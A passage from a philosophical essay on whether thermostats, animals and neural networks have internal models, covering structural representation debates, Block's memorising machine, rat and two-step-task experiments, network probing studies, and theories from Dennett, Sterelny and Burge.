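The critics think the thermostat has been judged unfairly. Morgan argues that receptors and structural representations are the same thing. He says a warning light for low oil is as much a measuring instrument as a fuel gauge, though it has fewer states. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, support him with an imaginary set of springs. One spring lengthens by a centimetre at each whole gram of load, so it shares structure with weight but misses smaller differences. Another lengthens only at every 2 grams, another at every 4, and so on. The last spring moves only once, at 100 kilograms, which makes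 it a switch, or indicator. Since no step in the series seems to remove the shared structure, they conclude that indicators are the limiting case of structural representations.

The springs are good evidence against a sharp boundary, but they also show how the lengths can gradually become less useful for prediction. If a 3-gram load stretches the finest spring by 3 centimetres and a 2-gram load stretches it by 2, we can add the lengths and predict 5 centimetres for both. If two sacks each fail to move the coarsest spring, we can't tell whether they would move it together. A grocer's scale that weighs one thing at a time doesn't make such predictions with either spring, so we also have to look at what the larger device does with the lengths.

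Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make a similar point about thermostats. They imagine a strip whose shapes no longer follow the order of the temperatures. Suppose it has six positions, and temperatures from 17 to 22 degrees put it in positions 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3. If the heater comes on at 4, 1 and 6 and goes off at the others, the room stays as comfortable as before, so the thermostat never depended on the order to control the temperature. But if someone scrambled the distances on a map in this way, the navigator would get lost.

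Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that the order is still there for anyone who knows how to decode it. A group of brain cells could represent a square even if the cells lay in a single row, provided that later processes treated them as belonging to a grid. This reply works for the cells because the later processes use the grid. But the scrambled thermostat's wiring only sorts its positions into two groups, "too cold" and "warm enough", and it would work equally well if we exchanged positions 4 and 6. That division is the only structure it uses. Nirshberg and Shapiro are willing to call it a very coarse structural representation. The two sides now agree about how the thermostat works but disagree about whether a single division is enough to count.

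Biological clocks are a harder case for the defenders. Morgan holds that structural representations occur in plants, and Artiga mentions that daily biological rhythms can keep time for some days without an outside signal. A plant's clock runs in a cycle that matches day and night, and it can prepare the leaves for dawn. It keeps running in the dark, and it shifts when light comes at the wrong point in its cycle. On a generous reading, it meets all four conditions. Facchin likewise argued that some receptors satisfy the whole of Gładziejewski's account, and concluded that the account does not pick out representations at all.

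According to Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Facchin later disavowed this argument because it conflated different types of structural representation. His later paper distinguishes a map, whose parts are all present at once, from a thermometer, whose possible states match a range of temperatures but occur one at a time. It also describes structural simulations, such as a shop's computer that subtracts sales from stock to track what is on the shelves. The delayed heater resembles the shop's computer more than a map, since the match lies in how it gets from one number to the next.

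Artiga thinks that the critics and the defenders have often meant different things by "using" a structure. He sets out five definitions, each stricter than the last, with an example that meets each one:

| What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Succeed because its states match conditions in the world | A cricket's cell that fires when it hears a bat |
| Succeed because relations between its states match relations in the world | A bee that has learned to link yellow with nectar |
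| Contain a component that responds to those relations | A brain that treats cells firing together as signalling one object |
| Perform varied calculations on its states | An insect that finds food by comparing the scene with a remembered one |
| Do this when the target is absent | A rat that runs through a route before taking it |

The cricket's cell does not meet the second definition. Suppose it normally fires 50 times as fast when a bat is near, and a drug raises this to 100 times. As long as the cell still distinguishes bats from silence, the cricket escapes just as often. The bee does meet the definition. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, bees there will learn to link pink with nectar, and the link will stop helping them find nectar when the paint washes off. Bees that learned on real sunflowers do better because their link matches a lasting connection in the world.

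Artiga doubts that even the strictest definition supports the view that shared structure makes something a clear case of representation. The cricket's cell also has a shared structure, in the weak sense, but hardly anyone considers it a clear case. The rat's map seems clear because the rat can use it offline, so perhaps offline use is what makes a case clear. He also doubts that the added conditions form a natural group, because a biological clock can run offline without doing varied calculations.

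This is a serious objection to relying on structure alone. However, offline use can't replace structure in the rat. A stored state with no inner relations could last until the rat needed it, but the rat couldn't use it to work out which of two untried routes was shorter. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that running by itself doesn't make something a representation, but add that what it produces must also resemble what would happen. For other purposes, a state without such structure may be enough. The lodger could learn from the red token that there was a 30 per cent chance of frost, though the token was not a map of anything. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, Miłkowski argues against Gładziejewski that structural representations are not the only genuine ones, and that one of Gładziejewski's conditions originally excluded some biologically plausible cases.

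Maley proposes that structural representation is simply analog representation, in which a physical magnitude rises or falls with the magnitude it stands for, down to some limit of resolution. A thermometer does this in one dimension, a simple floor plan does it for the position of each point, and a grey photograph does it for both position and brightness. One advantage of this proposal is that it excludes arbitrary matches. If 0, 1 and 2 degrees corresponded to columns 12, 44 and 5 centimetres tall, we could invent a relation between the heights that matched the order of the temperatures, but a taller column would not mean a higher temperature.

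Maley's account sorts representations into types and deliberately doesn't say what makes something a representation. He notes that a statue in his office warms and cools with the air without representing its temperature. He also gives place cells as an example of analog representation because, he says, nearby cells represent nearby places, but this conflicts with the evidence Artiga cites. The example could still work if the relevant magnitude is how often cells fire together rather than how close they are. Either way, a thermometer on the wall and a chart of tonight's temperatures are both analog, so if the chart helps someone expect the frost, that must be because of how they use it.

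### What a state is for

According to teleological theories, the difference lies in a state's history. For Dretske and Ruth Millikan, an inner state represents frost partly because selection, learning or a designer gave it a function involving frost. This allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function. It also means that two identical devices with different histories could differ in whether they contain a representation.

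Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. Suppose lightning makes such a copy of the woman at half past four, soon after she hears the forecast. The copy goes into an identical house, lights the fire, moves the seedlings away from the low end of the garden, and is surprised if the night turns out mild. She meets all four of Gładziejewski's conditions as well as the original does. But nothing has selected or trained any of her states, so on a strict teleological theory she expects nothing. Millikan had considered such a double in 1984 and accepted that it would have no beliefs.

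Millikan can say that her theory concerns creatures that really exist, and that a freak lightning strike is a poor test of it. We might also hesitate to say that the copy's heart is for pumping blood. Dretske can soften the result in another way, because he allows learning to recruit a state. After a cold night or two, the copy's states would begin to acquire functions of their own. But by then she would already have lit a fire and saved some seedlings, and we would have to explain those actions differently from the original woman's, although the same things happened in both women's heads.

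The history may still help to settle what a state is about. Nirshberg and Shapiro point out that a rough map of one town may fit another equally well, so its structure can't determine which town it represents. Facchin separates this question about content from the question of what makes something a representation. Morgan reports Ramsey's complaint that Millikan uses a single theory to answer both. Millikan holds that adrenaline represents situations that call for exertion, because its function is to ready the body for them. But readying the body no more requires a representation than filtering blood does. A bacterium that prepares for low oxygen when it gets warm doesn't seem to need one either.

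For the copy, present use could settle much of what her state is about without any history. Her state leads her to light a fire, cover a pipe and move some plants, and doing all three is worthwhile only if frost comes. The frog is a harder case because its tongue shoots out in the same way for a fly or a pellet. Someone might say that only flies feed it, but it is hard to explain why feeding matters more than any other effect without mentioning what the frog's parts are for.

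### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan gives content a much smaller role. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that a theory in cognitive science specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes, and that this part describes something real. In her view, the claim that the mechanism represents edges, or frost, is a gloss that the theorist adds to connect the computation with the ability we wanted to explain. An early stage of vision, for example, may smooth a pattern of light and find where the brightness changes most sharply. We call this detecting edges because, in our surroundings, sharp changes usually come from the edges of objects. In a world where they came from something else, the mechanism would compute the same function, but we would describe it differently.

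On Egan's view, the delayed heater does in fact add three numbers, but calling the sum a forecast of the room's temperature is a gloss. If the same device controlled a tank, we would call the sum a forecast of litres. This explains how engineers who agree about a circuit can disagree about what to call it. The view also gives a sensible result for the duplicate woman, because she computes whatever the original computes.

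It is less clear how Egan's view accounts for error. When a draught cools the room, the heater still adds its three numbers correctly. The sum is wrong only as a forecast, so for Egan the mistake seems to belong to the gloss that describes it as one. But the room is too cold because the sum leaves out the draught, and that is true however the sum is described. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski offer their account partly as an alternative to views like Egan's.

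Egan can agree, since she doesn't deny that a computation's success depends on its surroundings. The disagreement is sharper over the improved heater, which subtracts each sum from the temperature two steps later and uses the result to change its commands. We can describe this subtraction, too, without mentioning forecasts. But subtracting some other number from the temperature would not have corrected for the draught. To explain why subtracting the sum did, we have to say that both numbers concern the temperature of the same room at the same moment, and that the device had the sum two steps before that moment.

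## Can tests tell a system that uses a model from one that only behaves as if it did?

We imagined building the improved heater, so we know that it keeps its sum and checks it later. Nobody has a comparable wiring diagram for a rat. We can inspect every number in a trained neural network, but there may be billions, and none is labelled. So researchers mostly have to test an animal or a network to find out whether it uses a model. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that no test of behaviour could settle this kind of question, because a machine might have all its answers stored in advance.

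### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The idea comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one of the two speakers always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent character, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks one of the listed conversations that begin with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far.

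The machine would do as well as Aunt Bertha whatever the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's games look brilliant to anyone who doesn't know how he chooses his moves. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. If he is right, the same is presumably true of expectation. A table could list what the woman with the fire would do after every possible forecast. A robot that followed the table would light the fire at four without working out what frost does to a room.

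The obvious difficulty is the size of the table. If the delayed heater's thermometer has ten possible readings, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of readings over 20 steps. The right command can depend on the whole history, so the table needs at least one entry for each. At one byte per entry, the table would fill a hundred million one-terabyte drives. The heater's own rule gives the same commands using only the current reading and the heater's last two commands.

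The number of possible conversations is far larger. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, that makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception would refute such a claim.

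In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated the longest test a memorising machine could pass under the laws of physics, given how much information space can hold and how long it takes to fetch an answer from a distant part of the store. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds. He also argues, in a short article for computer scientists, that Turing's test can itself reveal the inner conditions critics want to add to it. If a machine of ordinary size keeps up a conversation for an hour, we can tell from its behaviour that it isn't a memorising machine.

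Block anticipated something like this. He says that anyone who adds a limit on the machine's resources has already made a claim about what goes on inside it, and so has conceded Block's point. That seems right, but the concession is small, since we can measure a brain's size without knowing how it works. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, concedes less. It claims that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But it is hard to see what the machine could say within the hour that would show this, because the programmers have by definition prepared for everything the judge might type.

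Some philosophers go further and say that a compact program with the same behaviour would need to represent concepts and reason, since nothing else could explain how it managed with so little memory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He finds it extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it would mean that whether a program has a mind depends on how fast its memory needs grow, even when two programs behave exactly alike.

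For our purposes the reply is also too strong, because a small memory need not contain a model, as with the robot at the sticking door. Block suggests a hybrid, with a fairly small store of prepared conversations and a set of tricks for everything else. He cites a 200-line program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father" and turning the user's sentences into questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

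### What identical behaviour fixes

We can infer from a machine's behaviour some of what it must store from one moment to the next. For example, the thermostat with separate thresholds for turning on and off has the heater on when a reading below both thresholds ("cold") is followed by one between them ("middling"), but off when a reading above both ("warm") is followed by a middling one. Any machine that behaves this way must store something that differs between the two histories.

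Other histories need no separate record. After "cold, middling" and after "warm, cold", the heater is on, and it will respond identically to every possible series of later readings. In general, two histories h and h′ are equivalent if, for every continuation c,

output(h followed by c) = output(h′ followed by c).

Once this thermostat has had a cold or a warm reading, its possible histories fall into two groups of equivalent histories, so the smallest machine that behaves like it has two states, "on" and "off". A larger machine with the same behaviour might also track whether it has had an odd or even number of readings. It would have four states, but we could merge them in pairs without changing its behaviour. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general result in the 1950s. If two deterministic machines with finitely many states have the same behaviour, merging all the states within each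 machine that respond identically to every later sequence of inputs gives the same smallest machine, except perhaps for the names of the states.

This happens because the groups of histories are defined by behaviour alone, which is also why the result doesn't specify how a machine stores its states or moves between them. One thermostat might store "on" as the position of a lever, and another as a pattern across a thousand transistors. One might calculate its next state and another look it up. The four-state machine does have parts that behave differently from those of the two-state machine, but no test of heating would find them.

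Nobody observes all of an animal's possible behaviour, so experimenters have to find situations in which a creature with a model would act differently from one without a model.

### Rats that learn without food

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually frame this as a contrast between two ways of choosing. In model-free choice, the animal stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result. If Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward that followed, and α sets the speed of learning, then

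Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)].

In model-based choice, the animal works out the value of an action from where it is likely to lead and how good it would be to get there:

Q(a) = Σ P(s|a) V(s),

where P(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s, and V(s) is the current value of s.

Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning were an early attempt to tell an animal that uses an internal model from one that only behaves as if it did. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points. Some rats found food at the end every day and steadily made fewer wrong turns. Others never found any and improved only a little. A third group found none until the eleventh day, but from the next day on they made about as few errors as the rats that had been fed all along. They had evidently learned the maze before they found any food in it. Tolman later said that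 rats form a "cognitive map".

The experiment is evidence against the view that animals learn only what is rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that the rats had a map. The unfed rats improved slightly, perhaps because someone took them out of the maze when they reached the end. This may have been a small reward that gave them a weak preference for the right turns, which might have become strong as soon as food was added. Other laboratories ran many variations over the next 20 years, and some found latent learning while others did not.

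Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a cleaner test in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and got another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food. Later, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others.

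The design depends on withholding food in the final test. If pressing had still delivered the spoiled food, a rat could have learned from the unpleasant result to stop. But the rat had not pressed the lever since its food became unpleasant, so a stored value for pressing would have stayed as high as before. To press less, the rat had to combine what it knew about the lever with what it had learned elsewhere about the food. This requires only one link, from the lever to a particular food, which hardly amounts to a map, but a robot that stored only a value for each action could not combine the two facts in this way.

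Adams found soon afterwards that the effect depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The usual explanation is that the lever-pressing had become a habit. Researchers have had trouble showing the same change in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which they tried to create habits through extra training, and all five failed.

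### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a test for people that can separate the two kinds of choice on every trial. As *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes it, you first choose left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one. There you make a second choice, which may win money. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, the usual screen comes up 70 per cent of the time. Each final option's chance of winning drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so there is always something to learn.

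The informative trials are those with an unusual screen. Suppose every value starts at 0.4 and the learning rate α is 0.5. You choose left, the yellow screen appears, which is unlikely after that choice, and you win. A model-free learner raises the value of left to 0.7 and chooses it again. A model-based learner raises the value of the yellow screen to 0.7, then calculates that left is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61. It therefore switches to right, even though left has just led to a win.

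| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats its first choice | Repeats its first choice |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeats it | Switches |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switches | Repeats it |

Daw's 17 participants did some of each. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if that choice had led to an unusual screen. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain has two systems and mixes their results. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) still describes this as the prevailing theory, with "goal-directed" choice in one set of circuits and habit in another.

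There are at least two reasons to be careful with the mixture. First, the task gives people little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not lead to better choices than model-free learning, and the numbers roughly show why. Even if the best option on the yellow screen wins 75 per cent of the time and the best one on the green screen only 25, choosing right wins 60 per cent of the time and choosing left 40, and the gap is usually much smaller. A person could have an excellent model of the task and not bother to use it. Second, participants may not have understood the task. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people's choices became almost entirely model-based with better instructions, and showed that someone who always plans, but from a mistaken idea of how the task works, can look like a mixture.

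Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, found the opposite problem. In their simulations, some model-free strategies "masquerade as being model-based", which can happen if the learner distinguishes more situations than the experimenter assumed. Suppose it treats "my last win was on yellow" and "my last win was on green" as different situations and stores a value for each action in each. When wins are more likely on yellow, going right tends to win more often, because it usually leads to yellow. After enough trials the learner has picked up two habits, to go right after a win on yellow and left after a win on green. If it now goes left, gets the yellow screen by chance and wins, it will switch to right, as a planner would, even though it has not learned where right leads. This is a greater worry with animals, which may train for weeks, than with people who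 play for an hour.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version of the task that prevents this imitation. The experimenters occasionally reversed the usual connections, so that left led mostly to yellow. A planner only needs to notice the reversal to adjust, but a learner with the two habits keeps choosing right after a win on yellow and reaches the wrong screen 70 per cent of the time.

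A still richer learner might pass this test too. It could keep track of which connections were currently in force and store a separate habit for each combination, which would take only four entries. But it would then have one record of what leads to what and another of where the rewards are, and its choices would depend on both. It would differ from a planner only in having to learn by trial and error what to do in each combination. One could detect that difference by giving it a combination it had never met.

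The same researchers also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, in mice doing the task. Activity there reflected which state the mouse's choice was likely to lead to. When they briefly silenced the region with light, the connection a mouse had just experienced stopped influencing its next choice, but rewards still influenced it. A mouse that relied only on stored action values would not be expected to lose the first influence and keep the second. Silencing a region is a crude method, though. It shows that something there matters for using the connections, but not that a particular brain state means "yellow is coming".

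### Reading and changing a network's inner states

Researchers can do more with a trained network, because they can record and change any of its internal values. The best-known early example concerns Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of the squares played, such as "d3, c5", and the network learned to predict a legal next move. The researchers never gave it a board or the rules.

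Li and colleagues then tested whether the network kept track of the board. They used a method called probing: they took the network's internal values after each move and trained a much smaller network, the probe, to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. When they trained the same kind of probe on an Othello network that had not learned anything, it got 26 per cent wrong, so most of the success could not be due to the probe itself.

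A successful probe shows that information about the board is present, but not that the network uses it. You could work out a room's temperature from how far its floorboards have swollen, even if nothing in the room responded to the floorboards. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's inner values until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. If the network used this information to predict moves, its predictions should have changed to match the altered board, and they did. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with 2.7 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have stored its responses to those positions during training.

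A later paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), shows how little one can conclude from legal moves alone. In one example, players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping any record of the game, will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

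Their main example is a network that learned to give directions in Manhattan from the turns taken on taxi rides. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The network's next turn was legal nearly every time, and it usually found the shortest route. Vafa and colleagues tested it with the idea behind the smallest machine: two routes should allow all the same continuations if they end in the same place, and differ in at least one if they don't. The network often failed this test, and the map they reconstructed from its directions had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Its route-finding also broke down when there were detours, and blocking 1 per cent of the streets was enough to cause this, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*.

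The network allowed different turns at the same intersection depending on how it had got there. A single stored map, however inaccurate, would not lead to that. A driver who wrongly thinks a street is one-way still has a model of the city, but he will think so whichever way he arrived. The inconsistency is good evidence that the network was not consulting one map, though it doesn't show what the network was doing instead. The same tests gave a better result for Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games recovered the true structure of the game.

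In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task. They trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it only a few of the correct values. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already used Newton's mechanics should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted its predictions in five sets of solar systems, they got five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

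Newton's law is a demanding standard, since Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' paths without it and certainly had a model of them. A planet's own mass appears in Newton's formula but has very little effect on its path when the sun is much heavier, so a network can learn little about that mass from positions alone. A strange formula may also be just the best fit to poor predictions, in which case the network needn't contain a strange law. But these points don't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be read straight from the positions. Nor do they explain why, in a broader test, the network often treated systems with very similar positions, speeds and masses as though they were different.

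Vafa and colleagues also ran this broader kind of test on Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. If it relied on the board, it should have given the same label to different games that had reached the same position, and it should not have lumped different positions together. The network pretrained on Othello games scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An identical network without that pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play had not made the network more likely to use the board for a new task.

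This seems to be because the network had learned to group positions by their legal next moves. When the researchers trained another kind of network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the right one. This fits the theorems on competence at many goals, including that of Richens and colleagues, which don't require an agent to keep a distinction that its tasks never test.

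This result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues because the two concern different questions. Li and colleagues changed the network's inner board and its moves changed, so the network uses something like a board to choose moves. It may still not use that board when it has to learn an unrelated labelling from a few examples. Quanta Magazine reports that today's networks seem to learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb, instead of world models. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found such rules inside an Othello network. But a network could fill in its board using many separate rules and then use the result as a single board.

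One of the strongest 2025 results on the other side is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The model produces one word at a time, but the researchers found inner activity corresponding to "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

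So a state that stands for a later word shapes the words before it. This meets one of the conditions taken from maps, since the later word does not exist yet and cannot cause anything. However, the model was going to write that word itself, so nothing outside the model could prove the state wrong. This makes the state closer to the woman's intention to light the fire than to her belief that there will be a frost. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

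### What each kind of evidence excludes

We can rank these tests by which rival explanations they remove.

| Evidence | What it excludes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a familiar task | Guessing, if the task is hard enough | Stored answers and rules of thumb |
| Success after conditions change | Answers that suited only the old conditions | Habits for a wider range of situations |
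| Reading an inner state with a probe | Absence of the information | Information that the system never uses |
| Changing an inner state, with the predicted effect on behaviour | Information that is present but idle | A simple causal link, as in a thermostat |

The order of the tests in the middle is debatable. A probe can succeed on a network that would fail as soon as conditions changed. Vafa and colleagues found that the taxi network's inner states appeared to encode the taxi's current location, yet the network failed when it had to handle detours. We therefore learned more from the detours than from the probe about whether the network uses what it has learned. But we can use a probe to find where to intervene, which we couldn't learn just by watching the taxis.

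Intervention is not decisive by itself either. If you warm the metal strip of a thermostat with a candle, the heater goes off as though the room were warm. This changes an inner state and produces the predicted behaviour, but it would persuade almost nobody who doubts that a thermostat has a model. When Li and colleagues changed a single disc, by contrast, several moves became legal or illegal at once, each according to the rules of the game, and in positions for which the network could not have stored a response. Nothing we could change in a thermostat would have such varied and orderly results, because the strip only switches the heater on or off.

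The size of the system matters here too, because a large enough table could pass any of the tests of behaviour, and someone could arrange its entries so that changing one part redirected all the others. A real network's limited memory makes this unlikely, as it did for Block's machine. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue from case studies in the philosophy of science that even a system with a world model may lack human-like understanding. None of these four kinds of evidence was designed to answer that further question.

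The evidence from networks is still incomplete for expectation. The Othello network's representation of the board concerns the present position, and the rhyme is under the model's own control. We would most like to see an experiment in which researchers find a network's internal state about a future event outside its control, change that state, and observe several different actions change accordingly. We can easily do this with the woman by telephoning her at five to say that the forecast was wrong. She will let the fire die down, leave the seedlings where they are, and stay out later.

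## Does having a model separate minds from mechanisms?

The telephone call changes the woman's plans for the fire, the seedlings and her evening, which is good evidence that she has a model of the night ahead. Like the thermostat, she is still a physical mechanism, so the question is whether having a model is what makes some mechanisms minds. Several philosophers and scientists have drawn an important boundary at some form of modelling, but they disagree about which form matters, so they count different systems as minds.

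### Trying actions out inwardly

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, sorts creatures by how they come to act well. Natural selection has fixed the behaviour of Darwinian creatures. Skinnerian creatures (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) try actions and repeat those that bring rewards, which works unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures (after the philosopher Karl Popper) test actions internally before acting and drop the worst. Gregorian creatures (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) also think with tools that their culture has designed, above all words.

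A Popperian creature needs what Dennett calls an inner environment to choose among actions it has never tried. The actions selected there are usually ones that would succeed in the outer environment. Dennett points out that the inner environment can't be a replica of the world, because a replica stove in the head would have to be hot enough to burn a replica finger. *E. coli* is Darwinian. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that has made it ill is Skinnerian, at least about that lever, while a rat that rehearses a route in its head before taking it seems Popperian.

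Impressive behaviour can mislead us about which kind of creature we are watching. Beavers build dams that take months to finish, but when the researcher Wilsson played them recordings of running water, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. A person building a dam would know what it was for and leave the loudspeakers alone.

The planning version of the delayed heater seems to be Popperian too, since it tries out two plans on a copy of its sum and carries out only the better one. If every Popperian system has a mind, so does this heater, and few people would accept that. Dennett doesn't say that minds begin with Popperian systems. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) describes his four kinds as cartoons, meant to mark plateaus on what is still a slope. He also sketches creatures in between, which rank their options by the immediate feelings each one arouses. For example, a rat that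 has been sick once after eating a certain food will avoid its smell. Dennett grants that this serves a Popperian purpose, but considers it a crude substitute for a model, because anyone can trick the rat with the smell. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment did somewhat better, since they also pressed a lever less, even though the lever itself had never made them ill.

### States with many uses

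The philosopher Kim Sterelny looks instead at how many uses an inner state has. As summarised in Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire*, Sterelny starts with detection systems, which link a cue directly to a response. For example, ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because of a chemical the bodies give off, and they will also carry out a live ant daubed with it. A detection system is enough in a "transparent" environment, where reliable cues indicate the things that matter. In other environments, selection may favour states that track one thing through several cues and states that can lead to many different responses.

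The last step in this series is the decoupled representation, which Christensen's *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* describes as belief-like on Sterelny's account. "Decoupled" here means mainly that the state isn't tied to any one response, whereas Gładziejewski used the word for a state free of present contact with its target. The woman's expectation of frost is decoupled in both senses. She could have formed it from the radio, the clear sky or a neighbour's remark, and it can guide what she does about pipes and plants as well as fires. The planning heater is Popperian, but it has no decoupled representation in Sterelny's sense, because it has one sensor and its sum is useful only for choosing heater commands.

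Part of Sterelny's case concerns error, and *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* defends only some of it. Suppose a hawk is overhead on one occasion in 100, and that a hen's alarm state occurs on 90 per cent of those occasions and 10 per cent of the others. When the alarm occurs, the chance of a hawk is only

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083.

Fleeing every time is still worthwhile if missing a hawk is more than 12 times as harmful as fleeing needlessly. So when a state leads to just one response, we can't tell from its error rate alone whether the animal would benefit from something better. The paper argues that Sterelny's account of such cases, in its fully general form, leaves out how common the hawks are. It finds his account defensible for states that aren't tightly linked to one response, given a suitable evolutionary model.

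### Perceiving and merely registering

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that representation begins much lower, at perception. An object of width s at distance d takes up an angle of about s/d in the eye, so a fly 1 centimetre wide at 20 centimetres and a dog 1 metre long at 20 metres both take up 0.05 radians. The eye receives only this angle. Early researchers thought a frog's feeding response depended on cells that react to any small dark moving spot, but later experiments showed that frogs respond to an object's real size. Psychologists call such an ability a constancy, because the response to a thing's size, shape or colour stays the same while the stimulation changes.

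Burge holds that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are necessary. A system without them only registers what happens at its surface, and we can explain what it does without asking whether its states are accurate. He accepts that anatomy changes gradually between an amoeba's sensitivity to light and human vision, but calls the start of perception a "cut in nature". He places amoebas and thermostats below the cut, along with the salmon's sense of smell, which guides it home across thousands of miles but can't determine both the direction and the distance of anything. Schwarz reports in *Review of Tyler Burge* that Burge also excludes bees flying fast along a route, and human sensations of heat and cold. On this view, the woman's feeling that her room is chilly is not perception, like the thermostat's response, but her sight of white grass in the morning is.

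This boundary does not separate systems that have a model from systems that lack one. The visual system follows certain principles when it estimates size from an angle, but Burge says it doesn't represent those principles, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. A frog could therefore perceive a fly without being able to test a jump internally.

The box jellyfish, which steers between mangrove roots with eyes that give a blurred image, is also a borderline case. Arnellos and Moreno (2021), in *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, credit it with a primitive constancy mechanism. It avoids objects 2 centimetres wide when they are near but not when they are far away, and it avoids objects 1 centimetre wide if they are very close. A simpler mechanism could do that, though. A 2-centimetre object 4.5 centimetres away and a 1-centimetre object 2.25 centimetres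 away both take up 25 degrees, which is about the smallest angle that triggers the response. So the case for constancy has to rest mainly on the finding that the jellyfish appears to judge an object's distance by its contrast, which fades with distance in water.

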